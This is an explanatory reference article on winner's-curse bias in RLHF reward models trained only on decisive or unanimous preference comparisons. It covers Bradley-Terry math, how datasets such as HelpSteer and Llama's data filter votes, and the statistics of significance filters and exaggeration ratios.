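# Winner's curse bias in reward models trained only on significant comparisons

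## What does a reward model learn from, and when is a comparison significant?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. They often discard comparisons that end in a tie, a split vote or a weak preference. Suppose that annotators prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and a developer collects three votes on each of many such pairs but keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators agree. A wins more than 60% of the remaining pairs, because three votes for A are more likely than three votes for B. A reward model trained on those pairs will learn a stronger preference for A than people have.

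This distortion, usually called the winner's curse, also occurs in other fields. When journals publish only striking results, the published effects are too large on average, and when geneticists report only the gene variants that passed a strict test, the effects tend to be smaller in the next study. How the distortion enters a reward model depends on what the model learns from a vote.

### How votes become rewards

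Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the standard design, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers add one small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward.

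The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers with votes. It dates from 1952, and statisticians also use it to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards and Δ for their difference, r(A) − r(B). The model then says:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability where it was. Solving the equation for Δ gives

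Δ = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that A wins. The quantity on the right is the log-odds of A winning, and it is what "preference strength" means from here on. At p = 0.6 the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. An even split gives a strength of 0, a 75% preference gives 1.099, and a 90% preference gives 2.197. The scale has no upper end, so a unanimous public would correspond to an infinite strength.

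In training, the network scores the chosen and the rejected response of each comparison, and the loss for that comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This number is large when the rejected response has the higher reward and close to zero when the chosen one is far ahead. Taken alone, a single comparison gives no reason to stop: the wider the gap, the lower the loss. Disagreement is what stops it. If a share p of the votes on comparisons of a certain kind go to A, the average loss is

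−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero only when σ(Δ) = p, or equivalently when Δ equals the log-odds of the votes. In the opening example, only the votes of the 40% of annotators who preferred B keep the learned gap from rising above 0.405. If a developer removes some of those votes before training, p rises in the data and the learned gap rises with it, because the loss does not correct for missing votes.

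Real datasets have fewer comparisons per response than this derivation suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response typically enters only one. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two language models, and 1.7 million votes cover just 130 models. That is enough votes per model to estimate each score directly. A reward model has to estimate scores from features of the text, so comparisons that the network represents similarly share an estimate. The "60%" is then an average over similar comparisons, and an exaggerated strength will also affect the scores of responses that nobody voted on.

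The meaning of the percentage also depends on why annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each annotator adds a personal leaning to the true value of each response and picks the higher total, provided that the differences between these leanings follow a logistic distribution. On that reading, 60% is a share of the population and a split vote reflects a real division of opinion. Dropping the split vote then discards information about people, though the developer may have meant to remove noise. The same formula also follows if the randomness comes from the act of judging, and votes alone are unlikely to show which account is right. The numerical scale is also partly a convention. If the differences between leanings follow a standard normal distribution instead, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.253 between the true values of the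 responses.

Developers can use a reward model in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model toward responses with higher rewards while subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They can also leave the language model unchanged, sample n responses and return the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit reward, which is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this implicit reward, so DPO should learn the same exaggeration from the same filtered data.

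### What "significant" can mean for a comparison

Developers have several ways of deciding that a comparison was decisive, and they are far from equivalent.

A comparison can count as significant because a single annotator gave it a strong rating. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Most developers reduce such ratings to a chosen and a rejected response before training. They can still use the ratings to filter the data, keeping only comparisons with strong ones. They can also use the ratings in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward difference, and the margin was larger for stronger preferences. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

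Another criterion, used in the opening example, is agreement among several annotators. A third applies when a language model judge scores each response. The developer then keeps a pair if the two scores differ by more than some threshold.

None of this is statistical significance in the formal sense. The natural formal test for votes on a single pair is the sign test. It assumes that people have no preference, so each vote is a fair coin flip, and calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction. For n unanimous votes, this probability is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Three unanimous votes give p = 0.25, meaning that annotators who flipped coins would agree on a quarter of all pairs. Five give 0.0625, which still misses the conventional 5% level, and six give 0.031, so a unanimous result needs at least six votes to pass. With one dissenter, passing takes at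 least eight votes against one, and with two dissenters, ten against two.

Most preference datasets have far fewer votes per pair than this, so most of the labels that developers treat as clear are not statistically significant. Six votes would also be too few to detect the preference in the opening example. If 60% of people prefer A, six annotators will agree unanimously, on either answer, only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference at the 5% level, a developer would need roughly 200 votes on that pair.

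The test also assumes that the votes are independent, which is often doubtful. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models panels of judges who share part of their bias. If the correlation between their biases is 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. This figure depends on the model's chosen parameters and isn't an estimate for any particular panel. But annotators who follow the same guidelines, or language models with similar training data, plausibly share much of their bias, so agreement among three of them may be little more evidence than a single vote.

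The choice of criterion matters less to the bias than one might expect, because the exaggeration comes from keeping comparisons based on how they came out. If a developer kept only the comparisons about cooking, the dataset would be narrower, but its preference strengths for cooking would still be correct. A developer who keeps only lopsided comparisons, however lopsidedness is measured, is selecting on preference strength, which is what the model is supposed to estimate.

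### From oil leases to selected estimates

The idea of the winner's curse is older than its use in statistics. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, traces the phrase to the same article. The engineers wanted to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned oil companies so little. Suppose a tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, and each company's experts make an estimate that is right on average. The estimates will still differ, and companies with high estimates bid high, so the winning company's experts probably guessed too high.

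This can happen even when every individual estimate is unbiased, because the auction picks one estimate out of many for being large. The resulting bias can even outweigh an error in the other direction, as shown by an experiment of Bazerman and Samuelson's that Thaler also reports. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth 8 dollars, to business students. The students' average guess was 5.13 dollars, but the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars.

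The winner's curse gets worse with more bidders. In Arbuzov's model, where bidders neither lower their bids nor correct their estimates, the winner among three bidders overestimates the value by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and the winner among fifty by about 2.25. Sensible bidders bid lower to allow for this, which is an early form of the corrections statisticians later worked out.

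Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. The winner of an auction for an oil tract may pay more than it is worth and lose money, or may make a profit but find less oil than the experts predicted. Only the second form, disappointment, carries over to statistics, where nothing is bought. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who ranks options by uncertain estimates of their value and picks the top one should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares scientific publishing to an auction in which the studies of a question are the bids. Journals may prefer to publish the most spectacular studies, which leaves readers with overvalued results. The paper cites a review of 49 highly cited papers on medical treatments, published between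 1990 and 2004. By 2005, later work had contradicted the findings or found smaller effects for a quarter of the randomized trials and five of the six non-randomized studies.

Genetics has the most developed account of the winner's curse. A genome-wide association study tests about a million gene variants for a link with some trait, and researchers report those that pass a very strict threshold. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, use "winner's curse" for the resulting overestimates. They adopt an existing distinction between selection bias, which comes from requiring an estimate to clear a threshold, and ranking bias, which comes from looking at the top of a long list. Both can occur in RLHF, at different points, and a developer could correct one and still have the other. Best-of-n sampling produces ranking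 bias, since the response with the highest reward tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Filtering the comparisons produces selection bias before the reward model exists.

The size of the winner's curse depends on what one compares the estimate with. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, lists three definitions in use. One compares the best estimate with the truly best treatment. Another compares the selected treatment's estimate with that treatment's own true mean, and this is the definition that suits preference data. There, the true value is the log-odds that a full, unfiltered set of votes would give, and the curse is the amount by which the preference strength learned from the kept votes exceeds it.

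### Direction and strength

A reward model can correctly predict that people prefer A to B but misestimate how strongly. Medical statisticians similarly call a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S error and one with an exaggerated magnitude a Type M error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats an example from Gelman and Carlin in which a study has only a 6% chance of detecting a real effect. When such a study reaches significance, its estimate is on average 9.7 times too large and has the wrong sign 24% of the time.

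The usual argument for filtering reward model data is that unanimous labels point toward the majority's choice more reliably than single votes do, so a developer who cares only about which response is better has a reason to prefer them. Sun and colleagues offer theoretical support for this focus on order. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the best response unchanged. On this view the Bradley-Terry model is optional, and in more than 12,000 training runs they found that ordinary classifiers, which aim only to get the order right, were a workable alternative.

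The argument holds for best-of-n, where only the top response counts. It is weaker for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The best attainable model then multiplies the starting odds of writing A instead of B by exp(Δ/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, a strength of Δ = 0.405 multiplies those odds by 1.5, and a strength twice as large multiplies them by 2.25. A uniform exaggeration is fairly harmless, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and developers tune β anyway. But no single β can undo an exaggeration that is larger for some comparisons than for others.

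With three responses, an error about the strength of a preference can also cause an error about direction. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer C to B, and nobody has compared A with C. The strengths are 0.405 and 0.847, so C should rank above A. Now suppose that the votes on A and B come from a source with a strict filter, and the votes on C and B come from a source without one. If the filter raises the learned gap between A and B above 0.847, the reward model will wrongly rank A above C.

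## Which comparisons are thrown away before training?

Developers' papers describe four main selection rules. A developer can drop ties and weak ratings, drop pairs on which annotators disagree, drop pairs that a judge or reward model scores too closely, or sample many responses to a prompt and pair only the best with the worst. Many pipelines combine several rules. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that most frontier language models are released without their preference pairs, so the public record is incomplete. The best-documented cases are Meta's Llama models, NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and a few open projects.

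### Ties and weak ratings

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta made annotators pick a winner and then rate their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta still trained on the weak preferences, with a smaller margin in the loss. On Meta's test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the pairs rated "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of those in the lowest category. If people were split 55 to 45 on these close pairs, about 55% would be the best that any reward model could do, so the low agreement doesn't show that the labels are mostly noise.

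For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest as "samples with similar responses". Meta described the reward model's data in two different ways, saying in one place that it used all its preference data except similar responses and in another that it applied the same cutoff as for DPO. It did not say how many pairs it discarded.

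A dataset from NVIDIA suggests that a cutoff like Llama 3's could discard more than half of comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result. Of the pairs that passed an earlier filter for disagreement, 22% rounded to zero, and they dropped these. A cutoff like Llama 3's would also have dropped the 33% rated "slightly better", leaving about 45%. This is only a rough guide to Meta's data, since the scales differ and Meta's ratings were not averages of three.

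Wang and colleagues discard comparisons with an average rating near zero as noisy, because such an average signals low confidence and might confuse the reward model. But their scale had no zero, or tie, option. They had left it out so that annotators couldn't avoid choosing and would look harder at small differences. Annotators therefore had to pick a side on close pairs, and many of those choices were discarded before training.

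*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs, for which NVIDIA kept the procedure. The team published the pairs that averaged zero but did not train its reward model on them. One cutoff can also affect two sources of data very differently. In this dataset, ratings of general, science and coding prompts cluster near −2 and 2, while ratings of multilingual prompts cluster around zero. Different vendors supplied the annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trained its people to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Under either explanation, dropping weak ratings would remove far more of the multilingual data, and the exaggeration would probably differ between the two sources too.

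A tie can also remain in the dataset without affecting training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* loads HelpSteer3 for DPO. When a pair has an overall preference of zero, the code uses the first response as both the chosen and the rejected response. The two rewards are then always identical, so the loss is fixed at log 2 and its gradient is zero.

### Split votes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), released before the preference version of the dataset, had annotators rate each response separately on a five-point scale. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so the extra two were needed about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed the roughly 10% of samples on which even those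 differed by more than two points, leaving 10,681 pairs of responses. Together with the vendor's quality checks, these steps excluded about half of all individual annotations.

HelpSteer2-Preference filtered direct comparisons by discarding some pairs entirely and keeping only the three most similar ratings for each remaining pair. If three of five annotators slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, only the three ratings for A are kept, so a 3–2 split enters the training data as a unanimous vote.

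In HelpSteer2-Preference, the retained ratings for each of the 7,118 pairs left after filtering all favor the same response, much like the three-vote example that opened this reference. One filter removes any pair whose three retained ratings span more than two points. The scale has no zero, so three ratings that pass this filter but disagree about which response is better must be a mix of −1 and 1. Their average rounds to zero, so the tie filter removes the pair. This is a deduction from the published procedure. HelpSteer3-Preference followed the same steps, so the same should hold for that reward model's training data.

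Together, the disagreement filter and the removal of ties discarded about 30% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. The disagreement filter removed 10% of the original pairs, leaving 9,125 before ties were dropped, so there were about 10,100 to start with.

Wang and colleagues support the filtering with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843 after the disagreement filter and 0.878 without the ties. But removing dissenting votes raises agreement whether the dissenters were careless or had different tastes, so the increase is weak evidence that the discarded votes were noise.

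The disagreements themselves provide better evidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual annotations of HelpSteer2, including the samples that NVIDIA had removed, and of MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. They didn't count pairs with only ties or slight preferences as disagreements, but annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 24% of all pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The researchers then classified a sample of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences in length contributed to 44% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref, and errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, contributed to 24% and 14%. The researchers conclude that individual taste explains most disagreements. The HelpSteer2 developers had already chosen a tolerance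 of two points partly because annotators can differ for subjective reasons.

### Small score gaps

Recent open pipelines that filter on the scores of a judge or reward model often set the threshold at zero, so a pair passes if the scores rank the two responses in the same order as the existing label. Djuhera and colleagues applied this test to five public DPO datasets. In four of them, the test alone would remove 20–30% of the pairs.

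Djuhera and colleagues treat most of the failures as bad labels. But if 75% of people prefer A to B and the reward model always scores A higher, a quarter of the labels will fail even though annotators made no mistakes. Some labels in these datasets come from people and others from language models, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish errors from minority opinions. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the largest of the five, and gave better average benchmark scores. Since UltraMix draws on all five, its developers must have discarded at least 30% of the combined data.

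Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale, discarding 35% of 40 million pairs and keeping 26 million. If their best reward model agreed with a pair's label, the pair skipped further labeling. Otherwise, language model judges decided. Liu and colleagues also tested agreement with a second reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked. They filtered because adding uncurated pairs barely improved their reward models and relabeling everything would have cost too much.

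They also reused some of the discarded pairs in an experimental model, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The swap corrects a mistaken label, but it turns a real minority vote into a vote for the majority, which distorts the proportions at least as much as deleting the vote would.

The largest reported share of discarded pairs comes from a narrow application. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. It started with five candidate transcriptions of each of 23,726 documents, giving ten pairs per document and 237,260 in total. A language model scored the transcriptions, and several filters, including ones for unsuitable score margins, then removed 79% of the pairs, leaving 49,170. Where possible, Cardoso and colleagues kept transcriptions that had fallen into endless repetition as rejected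 examples, because they wanted to stop this behavior. Since a transcription has a right answer, the filtering probably discarded few real differences of opinion, but the same loss would be more worrying in a dataset about essays or advice.

### The best and worst of n

Some developers never create close comparisons. For Qwen2, Alibaba's 2024 model, developers sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to select the most and least preferred as a pair for DPO. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote this rule and Llama 3's as examples of a common practice that they consider effective but wasteful.

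Chen and colleagues built similar data for translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic measure of translation quality, and paired the best with the worst. Thirty-two responses can form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, so this keeps 0.2% of the possible comparisons. Nobody had voted on the other 495, so no human votes were discarded. But the ranking bias of best-of-n sampling affects both translations in the pair, because the highest of 32 scores is likely to be too high and the lowest too low.

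Much of the rule's appeal comes from benchmark results. When Chen and colleagues added the closest pair for each sentence to the training data, ordinary DPO produced worse translations. A developer who wants the best translation model therefore has a good reason to leave such pairs out, even if the remaining pairs give a distorted measure of how much better one translation is than another.

### Does the rule depend on the outcome?

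All four rules use the result of a comparison. Developers also filter with rules that don't, which are the ones they could have applied before anyone judged the pair.

HelpSteer2 removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. Djuhera and colleagues removed duplicates and poorly written prompts. None of these steps depends on which response won, so they narrow the dataset without distorting the votes that remain. The same is true of removing a pair of responses because their wording is nearly identical.

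Some filters are harder to classify. "Similar responses" could mean responses with similar text, which a developer can check before collecting ratings, or responses that annotators rated as similar, which is an outcome. For Llama 3's DPO data, Meta meant the ratings. Developers can also filter by a reward model's scores before or after people vote. Votes collected on pairs already chosen for their large score gap are a fair sample of opinion on those pairs, but existing votes kept because they agree with the scores are not.

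Quality control of annotators can also depend on outcomes. During the HelpSteer2 project, the vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This presumably excluded some careless annotators, but it would also have excluded careful ones with unusual tastes.

### Where the missing votes can still be found

Measuring the effect of a selection rule requires data from before the rule was applied. Few datasets include this data, and some that publish individual votes omit the most interesting ones.

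| Release | Individual votes | Ties | Strong disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | Four per pair | Included | Included |
| HelpSteer2 with all annotations, from Zhang and colleagues | Three to five per pair | Included, as equal ratings | Included |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Up to three per pair, without outliers | Included, as an overall preference of zero | Removed |
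| HelpSteer2, original release | Combined ratings only | Included, as equal ratings | Removed |

The two releases from Zhang and colleagues are the most useful because a researcher can drop the ties or the split votes, train one reward model on the remaining comparisons and another on all of them, and compare their preference strengths. HelpSteer3-Preference allows this for ties but not for strong disagreements. NVIDIA supplies the individual preferences for each pair, but it removed outlier ratings, so a pair that appears unanimous may have had dissenters.

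Djuhera and colleagues published their reward model's scores for all five source datasets, including the pairs they rejected, so a researcher can apply different score thresholds and see which pairs each one removes. But these scores don't measure how people's votes would have split on a pair. MultiPref's four votes per pair are also too few to measure this, so even with that dataset, researchers have to pool votes over many similar pairs to estimate the true preference strength.

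## Why do effects that pass a significance test look too large?

The winner's curse is easiest to calculate for a single noisy estimate that has to pass a significance test. Suppose a study produces an estimate b of an effect whose true size is β. If the study were repeated many times, the estimates would follow a normal distribution with mean β and a standard deviation equal to the standard error, se. A researcher keeps the estimate only if it is more than c standard errors from zero in either direction. For the usual 5% test, c is 1.96.

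For preference data, β is the preference strength Δ of a pair, and b is the log-odds of the votes on it. The mechanism is the same, but the figures below don't apply directly to small panels of annotators, because the log-odds of three or four votes are far from normally distributed.

### The mean of the kept estimates

Write b as β + se × Z, where Z is random noise with a standard normal distribution. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio, β/se, and take β to be positive. Then b passes the test if Z is above c − s, which makes b large and positive, or if Z is below −(c + s), which makes b large and negative. If Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x, the chance of passing is

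P = Φ(s − c) + Φ(−s − c).

The average noise in the kept estimates is the integral of z × φ(z) over those two regions, divided by P, where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. From any point a upward, this integral equals φ(a). The upper region therefore contributes φ(c − s) and the lower one −φ(c + s), and the mean of the kept estimates is

β + se × [φ(c − s) − φ(c + s)] / P.

The density is highest at zero, and c − s is nearer to zero than c + s, so the bracket is positive and the mean is larger than β. An estimate is more likely to pass if noise pushes it away from zero than if noise pulls it toward zero. Upward and downward errors cancel across all studies, but many of the downward errors are missing from the estimates that are kept.

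This formula lets kept estimates with the wrong sign offset some of the exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure magnitude alone. Their exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The average absolute value is

β + se × [φ(c − s) + φ(c + s) − 2s × (1 − Φ(c + s))] / P.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved the main properties of this bias in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*; researchers had previously studied it mainly by simulation. The bias in magnitude is positive for every true effect and standard error. The exaggeration ratio depends on the effect and its standard error only through s, so an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 has the same ratio as an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10. The ratio decreases with s and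 increases with the threshold c.

Part of the bias comes from taking absolute values, which makes negative estimates positive. The average magnitude is therefore too large even when a researcher keeps every result. At s = 1, the excess is only 17% without the 5% test, compared with 149% with it.

### Power

The power of a test, P in the formulas above, is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Power rises with s, so the exaggeration ratio falls as power rises.

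If the true effect is one standard error, an estimate must be at least 1.96 times the truth to pass in the right direction. The formula for P gives a power of 0.1685 + 0.0015, or 17%. The kept estimates average 2.49 standard errors in magnitude, so the exaggeration ratio is about 2.5. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, an estimate passes unless it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth, so power is 80%, a common target in study design. The kept estimates then average 3.15 standard errors, a ratio of 1.13. The roughly 200 votes needed to detect a 60:40 preference correspond to this second case, since the true strength is 0.405 and the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.144, which makes the effect about 2.8 standard errors.

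The table applies the same formulas to other levels of power at c = 1.96. Its last two columns show two further problems with the kept estimates.

| True effect in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Kept estimates with the wrong sign | 95% intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 6% | 8.0 | 20% | 38% |
| 0.84 | 13% | 2.9 | 1.9% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% | 84% |
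| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 | under 0.01% | 95% |
| 2.80 | 80% | 1.13 | under 0.001% | 97% |

When power is below 50%, every significant estimate exaggerates the true effect, because the significance threshold is larger than that effect (Owen, 2016, *Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings*). Owen also corrects Gelman's example of a study with 6% power, where the power was apparently just over 5.5%, rounded up. At exactly 6% power, about 20% of significant estimates have the wrong sign, instead of 24%, and significant estimates exaggerate the effect by a factor of 8.0 on average.

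Power of 13% is the estimated median for clinical trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected estimates from 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews and inferred the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios. If a trial with median power reaches significance, it should overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Median power is this low because many treatments work less well than their developers hoped. The researchers don't blame faulty planning, since most trials aim for 80% or 90% power against an effect that would matter to patients.

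The figure of 2.9 applies to one kind of trial and overstates the exaggeration in a typical significant result. Trials with high power pass the test more often, so they make up a larger share of significant results. In the same data, the median exaggeration is about 1.7 for an estimate that only just reaches significance. The same distinction matters for preference data, because filtering changes both the mix of pairs and the apparent strength of each one.

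### Wrong signs and missed intervals

Gelman and Carlin illustrate magnitude and sign errors with a study of 2,972 Americans, in which the most attractive parents had girls as first children 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points, so it was significant, but a difference under about 6.5 points would not have been. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be even 1 point. If it were 1 point, a significant estimate would be 8 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 points, a significant estimate would be 77 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign nearly half the time.

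The calculation requires an assumed true effect from outside the study. Using the study's own significant estimate would overstate its power and understate the exaggeration. This is partly why *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two error rates are useful for teaching but help little with designing or interpreting studies. It prefers indices such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the sex-ratio study that is 6.5 points, which a reader can recognize as implausibly large without assuming a true effect.

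Selecting significant results also affects how often confidence intervals contain the true effect. A 95% interval should contain it in 95% of all studies, including those that failed the test. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. At 17% power the rate is 84%, as the table shows. With slightly more than 50% power, the rate is above 95%, because the test then mostly removes estimates that were far too low.

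Sign errors appear to be much rarer in practice than exaggeration. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, analyzed 16 collections of research results, from medicine to political science, with a model that adjusts for missing null results. They estimate that in every collection, at least 96% of significant results have the correct sign. Yet if researchers exactly repeated a study that had only just reached significance, the repeat would be significant in the same direction only 30% to 44% of the time. These estimates assume honest analysis and no systematic error in the studies. Under those assumptions, they support the usual defense of filtering preference data, that the remaining labels have the correct direction, but they also show that a correct direction is a poor guide to an effect's strength.

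### The gap in Medline

The effect of such a filter is visible in the medical literature. In *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019*, Barnett and Wren (2019) used software to extract confidence intervals for ratios, such as odds ratios, from papers in the Medline database, with more than 968,000 from abstracts and 350,000 from full texts. Van Zwet and Cator converted each interval into a z-value, the estimate divided by its standard error, and plotted the results. Remarkably few fall between −2 and 2, where results are not significant.

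*The fifth anniversary of a viral histogram* (Erik van Zwet, 2025) explains why the gap in the plot can't be due only to skilled researchers choosing promising hypotheses and samples of just the right size. Many readers had thought this might produce the gap honestly. A z-value is the study's signal-to-noise ratio plus standard normal noise. The noise blurs the distribution whatever effects researchers choose to study, so a sharp edge at 2 requires selection on the z-values themselves. Even if every researcher knew the true effect and arranged for exactly 80% power, a fifth of the results would miss significance.

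Unfiltered results show no such edge. Barnett and Wren found a smooth distribution in over 100,000 intervals from a project that used insurance records to compare every pair of 17 depression treatments on 22 outcomes and reported every result. More than 20,000 z-values from Cochrane trials also show no appreciable gap, perhaps because trials usually have a protocol approved in advance and cost too much to leave unpublished.

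Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek found that 84% of a sample of the Medline intervals were significant, but they estimate from their model that only 30% would have been without selection. For both figures to hold, a non-significant result must be only 0.08 times as likely to appear as a significant one. Part of the gap may have a less serious cause than unpublished studies, since some authors probably mention a non-significant result in the text without giving its interval. The collected intervals are still a filtered sample, just as the data for a reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference excludes the dissenting ratings, whatever the reason for their removal.

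### Thresholds and rankings

All the figures so far are for selection bias, which can affect an estimate even when it isn't compared with others. Ranking bias occurs only when there are several estimates to compare, but it doesn't require a threshold.

Suppose two options have the same true value and a researcher measures each with the same standard error. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. *Valuing Winners* uses Jensen's inequality to show that, in general, the expected value of the largest estimate is at least as large as the largest true value. The bias shrinks when one option's true value is far above the rest, because measurement error then rarely changes which estimate is highest.

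*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of the winner's curse in language model rankings, simulates pairs of models on a benchmark of 500 tasks. When the true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, a normal approximation puts the winning score a little over one percentage point above the winner's own true rate, which is more than twice the real difference between the models. When the true rates are 50% and 60%, this bias is close to zero.

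The two biases can also add up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops (2026)*, a system measures several candidate changes to itself and adopts the one with the best result if it seems to beat the current version. Choosing the best candidate causes ranking bias, and requiring an apparent gain adds selection bias if most changes are harmful. For example, a change tested alone that makes the system worse by e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e, looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the change appears to bring a gain of about 0.5e.

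### Larger samples and stricter thresholds

A larger sample reduces both biases because it shrinks the standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. A true effect that was one standard error in size is then two standard errors, which raises power from 17% to 52% and cuts the exaggeration ratio from 2.5 to 1.4.

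*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives figures for a modest difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups. With 48 participants per group, power is 40% and the exaggeration ratio is 1.58. With ten per group, power drops to about 10%, and around 3% of significant results have the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found the same pattern in comparisons of language-processing systems, where significant differences in accuracy are more exaggerated when test sets are smaller or the systems are closer in quality.

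A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. Moving from the 5% level to the 0.5% level raises c from 1.96 to 2.81. For a true effect of one standard error, power then falls from 17% to 3.5%, and the exaggeration ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.2. Fewer false alarms get through, but a small real effect must be overestimated by more to pass. Van Zwet and Cator warn that lowering the significance level to make science more reliable could backfire for this reason.

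The exaggeration can be much larger in genetics, where genome-wide studies commonly require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which puts c at about 5.45. A variant with a true effect of three standard errors would pass an ordinary 5% test 85% of the time, and its estimated effect would then be only 9% too large on average. It passes the genome-wide test 0.7% of the time, and its estimated effect is then nearly twice the true one.

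*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates* measured this exaggeration by randomly splitting data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, into three parts 100 times. For some genetic variants, the estimated link with body mass index was up to five times larger in the rounds where the variant passed the genome-wide significance threshold than its average over all rounds. The inflation was under 25% for variants whose p-value reached 10⁻¹³ or lower in at least one round, probably because their true effects were large enough to pass without much luck. A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration for any given effect, but estimates that clear a fixed threshold by a wide margin tend to be less exaggerated.

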